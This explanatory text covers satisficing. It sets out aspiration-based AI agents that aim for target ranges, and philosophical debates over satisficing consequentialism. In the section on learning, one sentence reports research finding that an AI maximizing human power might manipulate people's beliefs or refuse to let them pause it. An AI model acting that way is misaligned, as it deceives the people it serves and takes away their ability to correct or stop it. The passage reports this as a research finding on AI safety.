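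### How the agent stays on target

The simplest version of the algorithm has one metric and a single target value. Before it acts, the agent works backwards through a model of its task. For each state and each action in that state, it calculates the lowest and highest total it could still expect. It can hit any target between those two numbers on average.

Suppose one shop sells boxes of four apples, another sells boxes of ten, and the robot has time to buy one box. To get six apples on average, it goes to the second shop with probability *p*, where

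4(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 6

so *p* = 1/3. In general, the agent picks one action expected to fall short of the target (or just meet it) and one expected to reach or exceed it, then chooses between them with the probability that makes the average right.

Often a single action leaves the target within reach, and the agent has no need to mix. Say that a trip to the market could bring in anything from 2 to 10 apples on average, depending on what the robot does when it gets there. Its target of 6 is halfway along that range:

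(6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 1/2

When the robot arrives, the market is equally likely to be poorly stocked, with a range of 0 to 8, or well stocked, with a range of 4 to 12. The robot moves its target to the halfway point of whichever range it faces, which is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. The average target is still 6. The robot adjusts its target in the same way at every later step, so it always has a target it can reach.

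This seems a roundabout way to buy six apples, since the robot could have bought exactly six in either market. An agent could instead subtract what it has already received and aim for the rest, but that can leave it with a target it can't reach. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, which describes the results of an internship that Heitzig supervised, gives an example. An agent aims for a total of 10, and its first action brings in either 1 or 15 with equal probability. If it gets 1, it can get the remaining 9, but if it gets 15, it has no way to lose the extra 5, so its average total is 12.5. Rescaling avoids this problem because a point halfway along a range is always inside it, but it adds variation in cases like the market.

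Rescaling doesn't always keep the agent away from extremes either. Suppose the target is 6 and the agent chooses at random between two actions, one that can lead to totals from 0 to 3 and another that can lead to totals from 7 to 12. It gives each action the nearest target that the action can reach, 3 for the first and 7 for the second, and takes the second three times in four so that the average is 6. The other quarter of the time, it takes the first action and must then get the highest total it can, as a maximizer would. If it takes the second, it must get the lowest. Designers can reduce this risk by basing the ranges on the totals of two more moderate policies instead of the lowest and highest possible totals.

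### Several targets at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each. They represent this as a region in a three-dimensional space of apples, oranges and cost. The region must be convex, meaning it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points, because mixing two acceptable plans should give an acceptable average.

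With one metric, the agent needed two reference policies, one for each end of the range. With two metrics it needs three, whose expected totals form a triangle around the target, and with *d* metrics it needs *d* + 1. Suppose the robot can stay at home (no apples, no cost), buy 12 apples at the market for €6, or buy 12 at an expensive grocer for €18. If it chooses these with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, it will buy 8 apples and spend €6 on average. Any other point in the triangle has its own set of three probabilities.

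The agent doesn't have to follow the reference policies. At each step it picks one candidate action for each corner of the triangle, leading from the target towards that corner, and picks one more freely from all available actions. It gives each candidate a copy of the target region, moved and, if necessary, shrunk to fit what that action can achieve. Then it calculates probabilities for the candidates that keep the mixture of these copies inside the original region, with as much probability as possible on the freely chosen action.

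Dima and colleagues designed the method to be fast enough for large problems. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and the work at each step grows only polynomially with the number of metrics. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their experiments on small random environments, the number of attempts rose roughly in line with the number of metrics.

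### What the guarantee covers

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected totals will fall inside the target region if that region is reachable at the start. Unlike the bound for an agent that quantilizes each step separately, this guarantee holds over any number of steps, because expected totals add up from one step to the next.

The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, including the probability of every result of every action. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must always know which one it is in, and it must never return to a state it has left. That last condition is easy to meet in a task with a deadline, because if each state includes the time, no state can recur. A correct model is much harder to get outside a simulation.

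Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average. In the market example, a robot that flipped a coin between getting the fewest possible apples (2) and the most (10) would also average 6. This hardly matters with apples, but Heitzig's group points out that an AI managing the climate could meet a target for average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

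The household could rule out the coin flip by using the probability of an event as a metric, which Dima and colleagues allow. It could ask for at least a 95% chance of getting between five and seven apples. But this is a floor again, now on a probability, so the robot could still go to extremes to become more certain, like the AI told to paint one car pink. The household could add an upper limit of 97%, but then a robot with a perfectly reliable plan would have to fail on purpose at least 3% of the time. The algorithm reduces the problem a little, because the region can shrink from one step to the next until its upper end is below the maximum. An agent that starts as a satisficer may therefore end up avoiding the maximum.

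### Choosing among plans that hit the target

A maximizer usually has only one best plan, or a few that are nearly equivalent. Many plans can hit a target range, and Dima and colleagues want the agent to choose a safe one among them. They suggest several secondary criteria, including low variance, which counts against the ice age and the greenhouse. Another is similarity to a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks, which serves much the same purpose as a quantilizer's base distribution.

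Their most original criterion is disordering potential, which uses Shannon entropy to measure how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or set out to cause disorder. If an agent has ten steps left, and two choices at each step that always lead to different states, it could bring about any of 1,024 futures with equal probability, which is an entropy of 10 bits. An agent that avoids states with high disordering potential stays out of positions where a malfunction could have very unpredictable results.

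The measure counts possible futures regardless of how bad they are. A robot that can shuffle a pack of cards has a disordering potential of about 226 bits if the model includes the order of the cards. A robot with access to a single button that starts a war could have a potential of 1 bit if everything that follows is fixed in the model.

Because any such criterion is imperfect, Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing it. They combine the criteria into a single loss and choose each action with a probability proportional to

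exp(−β × loss)

where β controls how strict the agent is. If two actions have losses of 1 and 3, the agent takes the first 55% of the time when β is 0.1 and 88% of the time when β is 1. When β is 10 it almost never takes the second, and is minimizing the loss in all but name.

Simple criteria for avoiding extreme actions can easily lead to them. Heitzig's group worked through a task in which an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. They considered two rules that look only one step ahead. A rule that kept the agent's target near the middle of the range it could still reach made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. A rule that kept each day's harvest small made it do nothing for four days, harvest two apples on the fifth, and then six on each of the last two.

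Much of the safety therefore depends on the secondary criteria. The target range removes the pressure to get ever more apples, but it gives the robot no reason to buy them instead of stealing them. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is a safeguard, as it is with quantilizers. Heitzig has acknowledged that unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for this to work, so his group is looking for better criteria. Designers face the same difficulty when they write a side-effect penalty for a maximizer. But an agent with a target range can act cautiously without giving up any of its goal, as long as some cautious plan hits the target.

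### Learning to hit a target

Heitzig's group began with agents that learn by trial and error, then turned to planning with a known model after running into difficulties. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes the early attempts, which adapted the standard Q-learning method. A Q-learning agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

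The first version aimed a fixed fraction of the way from the worst action to the best at every step, but this didn't let a designer predict the overall result. In one small environment, a fraction λ gave an average total of 20λ², so aiming halfway produced an average of 5 out of a possible 20. The next version rescaled its target from step to step, as in the market example. It showed promise on repeated choices between slot machines with different payouts, but fell short in more complex environments.

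The main difficulty for an agent with a target is that it needs to know how good each action is, while a maximizer only has to know which is best. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 10, but an agent early in its training estimates them at 2 and 5. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 6 estimates that even the better action will fall short, so it takes that action every time and gets 10. In the experiments, agents with low estimates similarly began each episode by maximizing and overshot their targets. Later in training, they learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode to bring the average back down.

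Rescaling improved with more training. After a million steps, it matched the simpler subtraction method on a boat-racing task and the slot machines, but it still did poorly on an empty grid. This was a two-month project by someone new to reinforcement learning, so the failures are weak evidence of what a larger effort could achieve. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest learning is viable, and leave the rest to future work.

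More recent learning methods that use the word "satisficing" mostly don't make it the agent's final goal. *Sat-EnQ* (2025) trains agents to make stable, conservative estimates before they attempt full optimization. *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses satisficing policies as a step toward an optimal one.

Heitzig has also moved on to an objective where more is better. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase people's ability to achieve their goals, whatever those are, and that favours actions with better results without always choosing the best one. In the situations studied, this objective gave the AI many desirable incentives, but the AI might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it, if doing so increased their power overall. *A Fair Objective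 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same idea, again with soft maximization and no upper limit on the target.

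## Does satisficing permit preventing good for no reason?

Suppose an outcome is good enough if its value is at least 10. If you do nothing, the outcome will have a value of 20. You could press a button that reduces the value to 12, without gaining or losing anything yourself. The simplest satisficing rule permits an act if its outcome is good enough or if no alternative has a better outcome. You may leave the button alone, but you may also press it, because 12 is more than 10.

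Philosophers call this the gratuitous prevention of goodness, where "gratuitous" means that the agent does it for no reason. It is harder to accept than Slote's examples of people who decline something better because they already have enough. Someone content with 10 can leave the button alone, so pressing it is an extra step that only makes things worse.

### Why a different threshold doesn't help

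Ben Bradley made this objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), where he stated several versions of satisficing and looked for a counterexample to each. One version has a fixed threshold, as in the button case. Another permits any outcome within a set distance *n* of the best. If *n* is 8, you may press the button, because 12 is within 8 of 20. If *n* is 5, you may not press it, but you may press a different button that reduces the outcome from 20 to 15.

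Changing the numbers in a satisficing rule does not solve the problem. Suppose a rule depends only on how good the available outcomes are, and sometimes permits one that is worse than the best. In a second situation with the same outcomes, the best one will happen if the agent does nothing, and the lesser one will happen only if the agent presses a button. The rule must give the same verdicts in both situations, so it permits pressing the button. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* presents a dilemma for satisficers. If a rule rarely permits less than the best, it is nearly as demanding as maximizing, but if it often does, it will also permit some terrible acts.

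A rule could also forbid leaving a situation worse than it was before the agent acted, a version Rogers (2010) considers in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*. If the value is already 20, this rules out pressing the button. But if the value is 10 and about to rise to 20 on its own, someone who presses the button still leaves things better than before, so the rule doesn't forbid it. In Rogers's own counterexample, Smith eats a cookie, which prevents an improvement already under way. Without the cookie, he would have had just as much pleasure and other people would have had more.

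Bradley found one version that avoids gratuitous prevention. It permits a good enough act only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice. Leaving the button alone requires no sacrifice, so you may not press it. Bradley still rejected this version, because even a very small sacrifice is enough to permit the worse act. Suppose the machine gives you a sweet when you press the button, and the total is still 12. Leaving the button alone now means going without the sweet, so the rule lets you press it. Rogers calls this inappropriate rather than gratuitous prevention of goodness, because the agent has a reason but not a good enough one.

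### Mary's choice

In a 2001 article, *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder*, Tim Mulgan argued that satisficing can even permit killing an innocent person. In his example, a trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the line with two sandbags and a bystander called Bob. She knows the outcome of each option, and none would require any sacrifice from her.

| Mary's option | Result | Survivors, out of the passengers and Bob |
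|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops | 11 |
| Shoot Bob | His body falls on the line and stops the trolley | 10 |
| Throw the light sandbag | The trolley teeters on the edge and two passengers fall to their deaths | 9 |
| Throw Bob | The trolley kills him, then teeters, and one passenger falls to their death | 9 |
| Do nothing | The trolley goes over the cliff | 1 |

Mulgan expects a satisficer to accept the outcome of using the light sandbag as good enough. If it is, so is any outcome at least as good, including the result of shooting Bob. Satisficing therefore permits Mary to shoot him, even though the heavy sandbag is right beside her.

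Maximizers also have to approve of killing in some imaginary cases, such as when a surgeon could secretly kill one person and use the organs to save five. Slater explains that the satisficer's position is worse because satisficers approve of shooting Bob even though another option was better by their own standards. A maximizer can at least say that killing in these cases leads to the best result, and that our intuitions mislead us because murder usually has terrible consequences.

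In *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, Turri replies that throwing the light sandbag is not good enough. He proposes that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without an appreciable personal sacrifice. Mary can throw the heavy sandbag without sacrificing anything, so she has to throw it. The same reasoning rules out pressing the button. Turri sees no interesting sense in which it is too demanding to ask people to do better when they would sacrifice nothing.

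Turri anticipates that Mulgan might change the example so that Mary has a weak spine and would be paralysed if she threw the heavy sandbag. Turri's condition would then no longer require her to throw it. He answers that the condition is only a necessary one, so it does not follow that any other option is permissible. He adds that it is no longer clear whether Mary must throw the heavy sandbag.

But under this condition, throwing the light sandbag is not good enough, because Mary would still lose nothing by shooting Bob and one more person would survive. Only paralysis and murder could be good enough, yet most people would surely prefer Mary to throw the light sandbag. Turri acknowledges that satisficers still need a sufficient condition for an outcome to be good enough.

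### Requiring a significant sacrifice

Rogers tries to meet Bradley's challenge to find a version of satisficing that solves some problem for maximizers without permitting agents to prevent good for no reason. He first strengthens the condition about sacrifice, so that an agent may stop short of the best only if reaching it would require a sacrifice that is significant compared with what is at stake. Missing a sweet is not significant compared with a fall from 20 to 12, so you may not press either button.

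This makes the rule quite demanding when little is at stake. Rogers gives the example of Trent, who is relaxing on a bench and would be slightly happier if he walked to a snack stand for a candy bar. The walk is not a significant sacrifice, but it seems wrong to say Trent has a moral duty to buy a candy bar. In the final version of his view, Rogers therefore requires people to improve on a good enough outcome only if the alternative is appreciably better. He judges this partly by the effort involved, so a small improvement can count as appreciable if it takes almost no effort. The candy bar would add very little pleasure for the effort of getting it.

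Rogers admits that judgements about significance are largely intuitive and that he has no precise way to make them. He also says that his view forbids Mary from shooting Bob when throwing the heavy sandbag would require little or no sacrifice from her. He does not claim this for the case in which throwing it would paralyse her. Paralysis is certainly a significant sacrifice, so a condition about sacrifice can't explain why she is forbidden to shoot him in that case.

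### A limit on effort

Chappell thinks satisficers should limit how much willpower morality can require, instead of setting a threshold for how good an outcome must be. On his view, an act is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that takes no more willpower than a limit, X, or than the act itself, whichever is greater. He sets X at the amount of effort a person must be willing to make to avoid deserving blame.

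He uses "willpower" to mean the kind of effort it takes to get yourself to the gym, not the kind it takes to lift the weights. He thinks the willpower a moral demand requires explains its difficulty better than the sacrifice it requires. Suppose you could save many lives by donating a large part of your savings, which you have never considered doing. Now suppose you had already set up the same donation while sleepwalking and grown used to the idea in your dream. When you wake up, you only have to refrain from cancelling it. The financial cost is the same, but the second demand is much easier to meet. A demand can also be difficult without requiring any sacrifice, as when a lazy person would feel better for exercising but struggles to begin.

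Chappell's rule forbids pressing the button, whatever the value of X, because leaving it alone does more good and takes no more willpower. The rule also avoids an odd result about supererogation. If 10 is enough and doing nothing yields 20, a satisficer with a fixed threshold seems committed to saying that doing nothing goes beyond the call of duty. Under Chappell's rule, an act is supererogatory only if it takes more willpower than morality can demand.

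The requirement to do the most good for the effort is needed even when the agent is already doing more than morality demands. In an example from Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, let your arms be crushed to save one child, or let your arms be crushed to save both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. But if you are going to lose them anyway, it would be wrong to save only one child. A rule that only set a minimum would permit saving one, since that is better than saving none. Chappell's rule forbids it, because saving both takes no more effort.

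Someone might want to press the button so badly that they struggle not to. Chappell replies that someone who wants to make the world worse for its own sake lacks minimally decent concern for others, so X rises to cover whatever effort it takes to resist. He accepts an exception when giving in would free the agent to do something even better. In his example, someone struggling not to pop a child's bubble is asked to save a very effective charity, but has enough willpower for only one. Another possible exception is an innocent impulse that is extremely hard to resist and would cause only very minor harm.

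Measuring burdens by willpower also leads to surprising demands. In one example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions. He can save either five strangers or his best friend, and he knows he will be devastated for the rest of his life if he lets his friend die. While the pill is working, choosing the strangers takes no great effort. Chappell concludes that Adam must save the strangers, assuming that this is the morally best choice. Chappell suggests that readers who disagree could measure burdens by a mixture of effort and personal loss.

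The objection that Chappell considers most serious concerns personal projects. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and you could almost always do more good by putting the same willpower into helping others. His rule therefore seems to forbid the training. He replies that living by a policy of never pursuing your own projects might take far more willpower than giving up one of them. If someone would find it just as easy to direct all their efforts towards helping others, he thinks they ought to do so. He calls this reply promising but not decisive. The reply also depends on judging a choice as part of a lifelong policy, whereas the rule compares individual acts.

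### When slightly more effort would do far more good

In a 2020 article, Slater argued that Chappell's rule is too strict about people who do more than they have to. Suppose you have no duty to take your mother out for a meal, but you decide to take her to your favourite restaurant. If she prefers another restaurant, and the two of you would be slightly happier there overall, your choice is wrong under the rule unless going to her favourite would take more effort. By the same reasoning, someone who gets up to buy a drink from a vending machine acts wrongly if they choose lemonade when cola would make them happier. Slater accepts that a defender of the rule could call these very minor wrongs.

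He later objects that the rule is also too lenient. Suppose X is zero and you can do nothing, make 5 units of effort to produce 10 units of good, or make 5.1 units of effort to produce 10,000. The second option does as much good as 5 units of effort can achieve, so the rule permits it. Yet Chappell himself says it is never permissible to do only a little good when slightly more effort would achieve a huge amount.

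Chappell can sometimes avoid this result by raising X. If the heavy sandbag is slightly harder to throw than Bob is to shoot, we would still blame Mary for shooting him, so X must be high enough to require throwing the sandbag. Slater therefore returns to Horton's case, where it seems permissible to do nothing. Suppose you would catch a cold from the second child, which makes saving both children very slightly harder than saving one. You may do nothing, and saving one child is now the most good you can do with that exact amount of effort. Chappell's rule therefore permits you to lose your arms saving one child and leave the second to die to avoid catching a cold.

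A natural repair is to compare acts that take roughly the same effort. Slater uses donations to show a problem with this. Suppose giving anything from £50 to £99 takes about the same effort, but giving £100 feels much harder. Each £50 saves a child, and any money left over buys toys. Someone who plans to give £50 would have to give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys, although one more pound would save a second child. If the donor has to compare again at £99 and after each further increase, they may end up giving away almost everything.

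Another repair would forbid an act if a similar amount of effort would do significantly more good. If "significantly" means a large proportion of the good at stake, the rule protects Bob when there are ten passengers but perhaps not when there are a thousand. If a single life is always significant, then anyone who gives more than the minimum has to keep giving as long as a little more would save another life, while people who do only the minimum face no such demand.

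### Comparing the extra good with the extra burden

In *When Enough Is Not Enough* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2025), Weber blames these problems on the fixed limit. He gives two cases to show that no absolute level of burden is always acceptable or always too much. In the first, you have a spare bouquet that an elderly neighbour would quite enjoy, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Taking the flowers over is only slightly burdensome, but requiring it seems excessive. In the second, you are stuck on a railway track and can save your life only by blowing up a crowded train. Letting yourself die is extremely burdensome, but you must do it.

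Chappell could answer the railway case by saying that anyone who blew up the train would deserve blame, so X must be high enough to forbid it. The flowers are harder for him to explain because his rule requires every improvement, however small, that takes no more than X.

Weber's rule instead compares the extra good with the extra burden. For a better but more burdensome act *b* and a less burdensome act *a*, he calculates

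ratio = (good done by *b* − good done by *a*) / (burden of *b* − burden of *a*)

If this ratio reaches a certain threshold, *a* is impermissible. An act is also impermissible if a better alternative is no more burdensome. This second condition forbids pressing the button. Weber leaves open the value of the threshold and whether we should measure burdens by effort or by loss of well-being.

The earlier donation figures show how the rule works with a threshold of 20. The extra good below takes into account the donor's own losses.

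| Increase in gift | Extra good | Extra burden | Ratio | Must the donor make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to $3,000 | 99 | 1 | 99 | Yes |
| From $3,000 to $15,000 | 391 | 9 | 43 | Yes |
| From $15,000 to $30,000 | 470 | 30 | 16 | No |

The donor must give at least $15,000 and may give more. In the case of the child with a cold, the rule requires saving the extra life because it is worth far more than the slight extra burden. The rule lets you keep the flowers if the neighbour's enjoyment would be small compared with your trouble. You may take your mother to your own favourite restaurant if hers would be more of a burden to you and only slightly better overall. If the two are equally burdensome, you must choose the better one. Weber accepts this, but says people who find such choices morally trivial could replace that part of the rule.

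He also considers someone who can save a life with every €50. If the first €50 is worth the burden, the next €50 seems to be too, and so on until the money runs out. The philosopher Ulla Wessels has proposed a "bulk discount" that lowers the demands on people who already bear heavy burdens. Weber shows how to include this by making burdens count exponentially. If each additional unit doubled the total, for example, an increase from 1 to 2 would count as 2, while an increase from 9 to 10 would count as 512.

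Weber doesn't think the discount is necessary. Losing €50 hurts more after you have given away €1,000, so the ratio falls even if the threshold stays the same. This is reasonable for someone with modest savings. A rich person could give away a great deal before another €50 hurt enough to outweigh a life, but Weber denies any absolute limit on what can be morally required.

### How the ratio rule can permit harm

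A threshold high enough to let the donor stop also lets people prevent good for small rewards. Suppose pressing the button wins you a prize worth half a unit, and the total is still 12. Not pressing it would be better by 8 and would burden you by 0.5, a ratio of 16, so a threshold of 20 permits you to press it. The ratio is also about 16 for the donor who keeps $15,000. The rule treats the two choices alike because it doesn't distinguish failing to help from making things worse.

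One of Weber's examples creates a similar problem. You and a stranger both need a drug to survive, and the stranger has the only dose. Weber says that common-sense morality forbids you to kill the stranger for it, which he takes as evidence that there is no absolute limit on burdens. But one person dies either way. If nothing else makes the killing worse, the alternative has no better outcome, so the ratio rule permits you to kill. If the killing had further bad effects, the rule would forbid it only if they were very large compared with the burden of losing your life.

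Slater had already raised a related objection to a ratio rule that retained a minimum level of effort. In this version of the case, the heavy sandbag and the gun are at the ends of two equally dangerous paths. The agent will lose her legs if she takes either one, so she is permitted to do nothing. But she hates Bob so much that going to the sandbag would be far harder for her than going to the gun. The sandbag would save one more life, but if her hatred is strong enough, the extra effort brings the ratio below any threshold, and the rule permits her to shoot Bob.

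Weber removes the minimum, but Slater's case works without it. If we measure burdens by effort, Weber's rule also permits the murder. Slater considers using the effort that a typical person would need, which would remove the advantage of hating Bob. But the demandingness objection was about how hard morality is for the person who has to act. Weber could instead borrow Chappell's idea that malice doesn't excuse anyone, and refuse to count burdens that come from wanting to do harm. Besides the ratio, he would then need a way to decide which burdens count.

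### What is left of satisficing

Turri, Rogers, Chappell and Weber all accept that an agent may not pass up a substantial improvement that requires no sacrifice. Chappell and Weber extend this to every such improvement, however small. They treat satisficing as a limit on how much people have to give up, and hold that no amount of good is enough in itself. Chappell calls the general form of his view "constrained maximizing".

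Weber's rule has even more in common with maximizing. If G is the good an act does, B is its burden and *t* is the threshold, then a better act rules out a worse one whenever its value of

G − *t* × B

is at least as high. The least that a person may do is therefore the act with the highest value on this measure, or the better act if two are tied. With a threshold of 20, the donor's four options score 0, 79, 290 and 160, so the minimum gift is $15,000. A maximizer who gave extra weight to their own burdens would choose exactly the same gift. Weber acknowledges that his rule has the same structure as Scheffler's prerogative. He justifies it differently, as an account of when people deserve blame, so that he can still say people have most reason to do what is best.

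In reply to Turri, Mulgan objected that views like these are not really consequentialist, because they define obligations partly by how much the agent would lose by acting. Rogers replied that the agent's loss is one of the act's consequences. That is true, but the rule counts this loss a second time because it falls on the agent. Whether this disqualifies the view depends on how strictly we define consequentialism. But the double counting does show that the limit comes from concern for the agent, not from the idea that some amount of good is enough.

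### What would settle the dispute

Tucker still defends his principle that a person with a good enough option needs no excuse to pass up a better one. He says critics beg the question if they simply assume that a person always needs an opposing reason to take less than the best. He finds little argument for that assumption in the literature beyond Shelly Kagan's remark that the alternative is hard to imagine. But in his examples, the agent chooses between levels of well-being for herself. If his principle also applies to what we may do to other people, it permits pressing the button, and critics can cite that as evidence against it.

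The strength of this evidence depends on why pressing the button seems wrong, and two variations of the case would help to find out. In the first, only your own well-being is at stake. If pressing the button then seems foolish rather than wrong, the original intuition was about harming others, and Tucker's principle might still hold for choices that affect only the person who makes them.

In the second variation, the outcome will be 12 unless you press the button, which takes no effort and raises it to 20. Consequentialists treat causing a loss and allowing one alike, so they should judge not pressing this button the same way they judge pressing the original. People who condemn only pressing the original button are relying on a distinction that consequentialists reject, so a satisficing consequentialist has less reason to accept their objection. If they condemn both choices, the objection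 also applies to someone who merely declines to make things better when that would take no effort.

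## Where should the line of "good enough" be drawn?

Neither Chappell nor Weber says how much is enough. Chappell calls his limit on effort "X" without giving it a value, and Weber gives no value for his ratio of extra good to extra burden. Turri considers setting the threshold one of the main challenges for satisficers. He asks whether every act must reach some absolute minimum, or whether the threshold always depends on the available options. The answer matters most when the best option is extremely good.

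### Three thresholds and four options

Suppose an agent can bring about an outcome worth 100, 90, 60 or 10. One rule permits any outcome worth at least 50, another permits any outcome within 15 of the best, and a third permits any outcome worth at least half as much as the best. Now suppose the value of the best outcome rises from 100 to 1,000 while the others stay the same. The table uses "then" to mark verdicts that change.

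| Option | At least 50 | Within 15 of the best | At least half of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best (100, then 1,000) | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| 90 | Permissible | Permissible, then wrong | Permissible, then wrong |
| 60 | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible, then wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

When the best option is worth 100, a fixed threshold of 50 and a threshold of half the best give the same verdicts. When the best option is worth 1,000, the agent needs at least 985 to be within 15 of the best and at least 500 to reach half of it, and only the best option meets either requirement. With the fixed threshold, the agent may still choose an option worth 60.

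The pattern is clearer if the agent can choose any value from zero up to the best. The table shows the lowest value it is then allowed to choose.

| Best available | Level of 50 | Within 15 of the best | Half of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 85 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 985 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,985 | 5,000 |

An absolute threshold of 50 demands the most, relative to ability, from the weakest agents. The agent in the first row can achieve only 20, so it must maximize, while one that can achieve 10,000 may stop at half a percent of its best. Comparative thresholds require more as the agent becomes more capable. Allowing a fixed shortfall of 15 becomes almost the same as requiring the agent to maximize, since 9,985 is 99.85% of 10,000.

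Hurka raises a related problem for setting the line at an absolute level of achievement. A level low enough for ordinary people requires little of Bach or Einstein, while one high enough to challenge them makes no practical difference to most people. He finds comparative satisficing less counterintuitive here because it leaves the most talented people with some duty to develop their talents, though he still prefers maximizing.

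It seems right to require more of a rich donor than a poor one, as long as the ranking of outcomes is correct. But requiring more when higher-scoring options are available is dangerous if the objective is a faulty proxy. If an AI's best option suddenly scores 1,000 when everything else scores under 100, its designers have reason to suspect an error. Both comparative rules would require the AI to take that option, while a fixed level would allow it but not require it.

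### Measuring from what would have happened anyway

If an option is good enough when it is worth at least half as much as the best one, the verdict depends on where zero is set. The original options are worth 100, 90, 60 and 10, so the last one fails. Suppose we add 1,000 units to every outcome for the well-being of people the agent cannot affect. The options are now worth 1,100, 1,090, 1,060 and 1,010, and half of the best is 550, so even the worst option passes. A fixed level of 50 has the same problem unless we say whose well-being it covers. The shortfall rule avoids this problem because it uses only the differences between outcomes, and Weber notes that his ratio also needs only differences.

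We can avoid the problem by requiring a share of the largest possible improvement, as Hurka does when he describes comparative satisficing. The least the agent may bring about is then

baseline + share × (best − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the share is one half. If doing nothing leads to the outcome worth 10, the agent needs at least 10 + 45 = 55, so 60 is enough. If the same four outcomes are available but doing nothing leads to the one worth 60, the agent needs at least 60 + 20 = 80, so 60 is no longer enough.

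This rule forbids pressing the button that reduces an outcome from 20 to 12, because 12 is below the baseline. For the same reason, it forbids eating the cookie in Rogers's counterexample. But consequentialists treat causing a loss and allowing one alike, so it is hard for them to explain why the baseline should matter.

A ceiling on effort needs no baseline. Suppose an agent can bring about outcomes worth 10, 60, 90 or 100, which take 0, 2, 5 and 12 units of effort respectively, and the ceiling is 5. Under Chappell's rule, the agent must bring about at least 90. If the value of the best outcome rises to 1,000 but it still takes 12 units, 90 remains permissible. If it also comes to take only 4 units, the agent must choose it. More power therefore requires more of the agent only when it makes good results easier to achieve.

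The ceiling can move. In an example from Chappell, a selfish person needs great effort to treat others decently, so the ceiling is high. When the same person later becomes more sympathetic and needs only a quarter of the effort, the ceiling falls to a quarter of its old value. The decent acts that morality requires may stay much the same.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Norcross considers every cut-off for rightness arbitrary, even the maximizer's. Lawlor (2009), in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, replies that Norcross cannot justify this claim. A satisficer still has to say what makes one choice better than another.

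A line can be precise without being well placed. Chappell compares maximizing with a view on which only the worst available act is wrong. That view's line is just as exact as the maximizer's, but hardly anyone would draw it there.

A line can also be real without being precise. No exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who are not, yet some people are clearly bald. Similarly, a satisficer can say that a gift of 9 or 11 percent is a borderline case, while a millionaire who gives nothing clearly acts wrongly. Vagueness explains why nobody can name the exact figure, but not why there should be a line at all. Norcross could answer that "wrong", like "bald", is only a rough label for part of a scale.

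A threshold for "good enough" would be less arbitrary if the good had a natural limit. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that happiness does, so a happy person cannot become happier, just as a circle cannot become rounder. Hurka disagrees, because a happy person could still feel more intensely satisfied with life as a whole. He thinks instead that morality does not require us to make happy people happier. If he is right, we cannot set the threshold just by finding the point where happiness stops increasing.

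### Tying the line to blame

Chappell thinks critics call the line arbitrary because it is unclear what the line is supposed to mark. Before asking where "good enough" begins, we should ask what an act has to be good enough for, and he offers two answers.

One way to draw the line is by the balance of reasons, as on Lawlor and Portmore's view. If there is a fact about how strong a person's moral and non-moral reasons are, it determines when that person may refuse a better outcome.

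Chappell prefers to count an act as good enough when it is compatible with caring adequately about others, the same idea that underlies his limit on effort. Blame also helps to explain why there is a line at all. Goodness varies continuously, but blaming someone slightly is sharply different from not blaming them. Weber similarly argues that moral blame is too serious to diminish to nothing without our noticing, since even mild moral blame hurts, while we can shrug off a charge of bad taste.

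This reply would be circular if people deserved blame only because they had done something impermissible. But Chappell explains permissibility in terms of blame, which he argues is easier to understand. He does not claim that this argument is decisive.

Concern for others also comes in degrees, which raises the harder problem of how much is adequate. Chappell takes the answer from an independent theory of blame, although he lets our judgements about how much effort morality can require influence that theory. He explains the purpose of the line but does not supply the theory of blame needed to locate it.

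Weber accepts that a tiny difference in good or burden can change his verdict when the ratio is close to the threshold. If the verdict seems wrong, he says, we should move the threshold rather than abandon it. He adds that tiny differences can change a maximizer's verdicts too. In the first table, a maximizer would judge an outcome worth 99.9 wrong and one worth 100 right.

### Lines drawn for a purpose

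Some lines are useful even though people could have put them elsewhere. Drivers need a speed limit they can remember, and the police need one they can enforce. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour serves these purposes even though driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51, while a limit of 20 or 150 would serve them badly.

A consequentialist could choose a standard for giving in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people with equal incomes would pledge 10 percent, but only 300 of them would pledge 20 percent. Asking for 10 percent would raise the equivalent of 100 incomes, and asking for 20 percent would raise 60. That is a good reason to ask for 10 percent. It depends on how people respond to each request, which researchers can study.

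Chappell objects that a merely conventional boundary has no moral significance, so agents would be mistaken to care about it. This seems too strong, since drivers have reason to care about a speed limit that other people rely on. But Chappell is right that such a line cannot show what a person deserves blame for. He grants that it is of some practical interest to ask which standard would have the best results if we aimed at it, but he denies that the answer has any special authority. He also points out that choosing standards this way might not itself have the best results.

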